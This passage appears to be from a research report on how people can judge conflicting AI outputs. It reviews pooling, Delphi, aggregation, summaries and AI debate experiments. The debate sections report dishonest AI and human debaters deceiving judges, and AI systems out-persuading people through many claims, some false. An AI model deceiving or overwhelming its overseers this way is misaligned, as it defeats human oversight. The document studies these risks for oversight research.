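Correcting the totals removed 35% of the analysts' error, and pooling all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61%. The ACH group's error was 0.05 higher than that of analysts who chose their own approach. Most of that difference came from the ACH users' higher totals, and it almost disappeared after the correction. Simple arithmetic can therefore correct most of the harm that ACH seemed to do in this trial.

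The same treatment removes about 60% of the error in random numbers, so the 61% is less impressive than it sounds. Averaging pulls answers towards the middle, and the right answers in this problem weren't very far from 25% each. Larger pools of analysts ranked the tribes more accurately, while larger pools of random numbers didn't, which is better evidence that pooling brought out real knowledge. The researchers used only one problem, so the size of the gain could be quite different on others.

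Adding a second analyst to the pool and then a third brought clear gains, but no single addition after that did. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent didn't help. Karvetski and colleagues likewise found that correction and pooling greatly improved accuracy in their experiment, where neither structured method helped.

The manager can correct her own totals, but she needs colleagues if she wants to pool judgments. Two colleagues could read the same five outputs and write down their own probabilities before the three compare notes. Their errors would still be partly shared, like the AI systems' errors, because all three would have read the same misleading sentences.

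Evidence from working agencies is less clear. Stastny and Lehner (2018) reported that a prediction market inside the US intelligence community, which combined many analysts' forecasts, was substantially more accurate than conventional analysis on the same questions. Mandel (2019) favours pooling forecasts, but advises some scepticism about that comparison and about whether the wisdom of the crowd explains the result.

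### Separate ratings and structured groups

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed the *Mediating Assessments Protocol* in 2019 for large business decisions. Like ACH, it has people judge the parts of a problem separately, but it doesn't use ACH's scoring rule. The decision-makers choose a few questions in advance and rate each one on its own evidence. Only when they have all the ratings do they form an overall view, through discussion and intuition. The manager might rate stock, transport and payment separately, so that a first impression from the 0.80 forecast couldn't influence all three ratings.

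Support for separate ratings comes largely from research on hiring. In a 2022 meta-analysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues, ratings from structured interviews correlated at 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. But structured interviews also ask every candidate the same questions, so it isn't clear how much of the advantage comes from separate ratings. Interviewers also don't usually have to reconcile five conflicting reports on one candidate.

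Structured group methods try to pool people's knowledge without letting the most forceful person decide. In the *Delphi* method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. In the experiments Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed in 1999, Delphi groups did better than a plain average of separate judgments in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two.

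The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. Participants use it to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and they don't have to agree. Victoria Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol with 76 people in eight groups, who predicted 14 measurable events on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and discussion improved both. People in such groups may each bring different knowledge, but colleagues who have all read the same AI panel have less to tell each other, unless they first divide the outputs among themselves.

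### The size of the table

None of the ACH trials varied the number of conflicting items. The British analysts had 12 items and four hypotheses, the graffiti cases had three items and two hypotheses, and the layout studies had 12 items and two hypotheses. ACH failed to help with either three or 12 items, but the people and tasks differed, so comparing these results doesn't show how the number of items affects performance. Dhami and colleagues ask future researchers to vary the number of items and the number of hypotheses.

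This omission matters because the US handbook recommends ACH for large amounts of data, and 12 items is not a large amount. The method could start to help at 50 items, when nobody can manage without notes, or it could become unworkable because the table grows with the number of outputs. With two hypotheses and three reasons per output, five outputs need 30 consistency ratings and nine need 54. The software version also asks for the credibility and relevance of every item, which raises the totals to 60 and 108. At ten seconds per rating, the manager would need ten minutes for five outputs and 18 for nine. With only ten minutes, she would leave 48 of the 108 ratings undone.

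## Aggregation, summaries and debate as aids to the judge

Training is meant to help the manager cope with nine outputs, but she could instead reduce how much she has to judge. Software could average the forecasts, another AI system could summarise them, or two systems could debate the case in front of her. With any of these aids, she would not see some of the panel's output.

### One number instead of five

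An automatic aggregator averages the five forecasts and shows the manager only the result, 0.54. She no longer has to compare the forecasts, but she can't tell whether they were all close to 0.54 or ranged from 0.20 to 0.80. A wide range suggests there is something worth investigating. If the systems disagree mainly about the strike vote, a call to the port might settle the disagreement and save her the cost of a backup supplier.

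A majority vote can also discard a right answer. When the majority of Kohli's nine language models was wrong, at least one model was right about four times in five. A judge who saw only the majority's answer would have missed the right one, but seeing all nine answers would have helped her only if she could tell which dissenting answer to believe.

People often can't do this even with a single AI system. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary AI advice with the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI system answer separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers reconstructed the results from ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake.

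The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The table shows the results when the AI and the first person disagreed.

| | Person who saw the AI's advice | Second person, without advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: chose its answer | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: rejected its answer | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, whether they or the AI was right. With the tree, people scored 10.4 points higher than with advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points lower when it was wrong. By these figures, the tree is better overall than advice if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time, and in these datasets it was right 77% of the time.

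The tree takes more labor, because it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. That person's help may also explain part of the gain, since people in the comparison had help only from the AI. The tree did worse than advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all on spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time.

These datasets had one AI system each, so they don't show whether people would accept a number that combines five. People might ignore it, as Sieck and Arkes's participants ignored a helpful equation about jurors, or they might accept it too readily. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 314 people faced difficult questions about films and could decline to answer. They declined 36% of the time without AI and much less often when they could consult an AI tool. The same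 thing happened in a second experiment, where every AI response was wrong. A manager who sees only 0.54 might likewise decide at once when she should wait for news from the port.

### Showing only the disagreements

Software can also settle the easy cases and leave the conflicts to a person. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes an AI system that runs experiments to improve a search engine. Three language models vote on which idea to try next and whether to keep a code change, each giving a short reason. When they disagree about direction, a human scientist reads the reasons and breaks the tie. This happens on only a small fraction of votes.

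In this arrangement the scientist sees a correct minority answer, but not a mistake that all three models make. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models classify what went wrong for pupils in 100 items from maths tutoring conversations. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.76 to 0.78 between pairs of models but only 0.52 to 0.60 between the models and the answers that human raters had settled on. A person who reviewed only the models' disagreements would have missed many of their errors.

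She could also review a random sample of unanimous cases. If unanimous models are wrong 9% of the time, as Kohli's were, a sample of 100 would contain about nine mistakes.

### Summaries of the disagreement

A summary can keep some of the reasons that an average leaves out. Another AI system reads the five outputs and writes a paragraph about where they differ. The manager has less to read, but she has to trust a sixth output, and she can't check it fully without reading the other five.

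The summary may leave out the reason that matters. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), many summarisation systems favour majority views because they rely on how often a point appears. If three of the manager's systems mention the supplier's punctual record and one mentions the strike vote, the record may take up most of the summary, even if all three systems took it from the same source.

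*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well AI summaries represent minority opinions. For each of two questions, the researchers collected opinions from 1,000 people in the United States, who also said whether they considered their view a minority one. Every model tested represented minority opinions less well than other opinions.

A summary of five outputs should lose less information than a summary of 1,000 opinions because it has much less to cover. The test also measured how well a summary represented people's views, so it doesn't show whether readers would make better decisions.

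The more the manager would miss by herself, the more a summary can leave out and still help her. Suppose she notices a decisive reason 70% of the time when she reads all five outputs, and 95% of the time when it appears in a short summary. The summary then helps only if it includes that reason at least 74% of the time (0.70/0.95). If she would notice the reason only half the time among nine outputs, the summary would need to include it only 53% of the time (0.50/0.95). A mediocre summary could therefore be useful for a large panel even if it would be harmful for a small one.

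An AI system can also criticise the outputs instead of condensing them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critics also reported problems that didn't exist, which a manager would have to spend time ruling out.

### How debate narrows the comparison

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. It depends on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

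The manager could have one system argue that the order will arrive on time and another that it will be late. Her 15 reasons form 105 pairs, and she has trouble seeing which ones matter. The system arguing that the order will be late can connect two reasons for her by pointing out that the spare trucks are useless if the supplier withholds the goods over the unpaid invoice. She then only has to judge whether the other system has a good reply.

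In a debate between two answers, the judge doesn't see any third answer or any fact that neither side mentions. She also can't see how unevenly the panel was split, because the debate gives both answers equal space even if eight of nine systems favoured one of them.

### Experiments with human judges

Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Researchers usually assign the answer so that the adviser is right half the time.

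In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about science fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could read the stories and quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Some debaters were people, mostly from a university debating team, and the others were copies of GPT-4. Debates between people took 2.7 rounds on average and showed judges 3.5% of the story, compared with 4.0 rounds and 5.8% for human consultancies.

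In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), language models debated questions that judges lacked the information to answer. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for a naive baseline.

More recent experiments tested judges on topics they already had beliefs about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims about the disease after GPT-4o had argued from scientific sources. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known technologies, and about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

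| Experiment | Debaters and advisers | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% |

Debate between copies of GPT-4 did not help judges more than a single GPT-4 consultant did. One reason is that GPT-4 argued badly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, which left more errors for debate between humans to prevent.

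In the COVID-19 experiment, judges with mainstream views did much better after debate than after consultancy (71% against 56%), but the difference among sceptics (69% against 64%) was not statistically significant. Judges were also better calibrated after debate (a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335), though always answering 50% would have scored almost as well.

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after debate and barely changed after consultancy. But the debate group started ten points lower, and people who are mostly guessing tend to score closer to 50% when they guess again. With about 100 people in the group, 58% is only about one and a half standard errors above chance. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. Averaged over all three groups, accuracy rose from 48% to 58%, which is harder to attribute to luck. The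 claims came from the researchers, and no outside experts checked them.

Judges' confidence after these debates was a useful guide to whether they were right. In the data that Carro and colleagues pooled to study confidence, judges were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when they reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100. The manager could act on her judgment when a debate leaves her confident and look for more information when it doesn't.

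### Single advisers that are usually right

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because few people would keep using an AI system that was right only half the time. The COVID-19 results allow a rough estimate for better advisers. Judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37% of the time when it didn't. If the consultant is right in a share *q* of cases and judges respond in the same way, then

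accuracy = 0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*)

Judges' accuracy with a consultant reaches debate's 70% when *q*, the share of the time the consultant is right, is about 0.70. With a consultant that was right 80% of the time, judges would be right about 75% of the time, more often than with debate. The exact figure is uncertain because judges might respond differently to a consultant they knew to be reliable.

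In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic adviser. They told 192 people that a language model was usually right, and chose questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language so that the model answered three in four correctly. Everyone could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers.

People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, which was not a significant difference. Someone who copied the model's original answers would have been right 75% of the time. The arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but less willing to follow it in general. Second opinions had a similar effect in the film review experiments. The two arguments were also a weaker aid than a full debate, because they didn't respond to each other.

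Debate seems to help most when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Carro and colleagues report that in earlier studies where debaters had no such advantage, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered directly. The manager would gain more from a debate in which the systems could quote the supplier's records or the port's announcements, and she could check the quotations, than from one about facts already on her screen.

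### Where judges still go wrong

A debate is shorter than the panel it replaces, but the judge still has to pay attention. Michael and colleagues examined the human debates that judges got wrong. In 38% of them, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. The categories overlap because a debate could go wrong in several ways.

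The researchers suggest making judges wait for another round after the first one and after any change of mind. The manager could easily adopt this rule. If one speech convinces her that the order will be late, she should read the reply before she pays for the backup.

She could also ask coworkers to judge the same debate. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' answers by a vote weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before debate to 65% afterwards. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

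### Persuasive arguments that aren't true

Debate relies on better arguments persuading judges, but an argument can persuade people without being true. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much written conversations changed people's agreement with policy positions. On a 100-point scale, AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did.

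The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People were also poor at detecting false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their feeling that the other side had lied or made things up.

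If one AI system gives the manager nine reasons and another gives three, she may find the first more convincing even if several of its reasons are false.

It is less clear how far the result counts against debate. Policy positions have no correct answer, so the experiments measured changes of opinion, not errors. More importantly, each person heard only one side, whereas an opponent in a debate can point out a false claim. Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive helped judges identify the truth. According to Recchia and colleagues, the same study found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often. Persuasive skill may therefore help judges when two opponents debate, even if it is dangerous in a single adviser.

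Limits on length also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it became no more persuasive than coached debaters. The debates in the table also had length limits. Without them, a dishonest debater could make more false claims than its opponent had time to answer.

The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, which is too slow to help a manager who has to decide today.

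These replies don't settle the matter, because nobody knows how well the most skilled dishonest debater could do. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed better strategies for deceiving judges. When Carro and colleagues had copies of one language model discuss a debate in groups of three, lone members with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while lone members with a wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. The pattern reversed in groups of different models. Those judges were AI systems, so the result may not apply to people, but it shows that the true side doesn't always have the advantage.

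### Comparing aids with training

None of these experiments compared an aid with training for judges on the same task. Hackenburg and colleagues made a related comparison, but they trained the persuaders. Eight hours with a coaching tool made 43 elite debaters one point more persuasive, a difference that was not statistically significant. Restricting the AI's messages removed its advantage over them. These results don't show whether people could learn to resist persuasion, or whether shorter messages would make their judgments more accurate.

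Aids and training can also work together. Calibration feedback helped Sieck and Arkes's participants partly by getting them to use the equation they had neglected. The judges in the story experiment learned the right answer after every session, so their 84% accuracy reflects practice as well as debate.

Researchers could separate the effects of training and an aid by giving some managers a course, some an aid, some both and some neither, then testing each group with three outputs and with nine. If accuracy is around 75%, they would need about 1,200 independent judgments per group for each number of outputs to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference between the course and the aid. They should then retest everyone without the aid, including on cases where only one system found the decisive fact.
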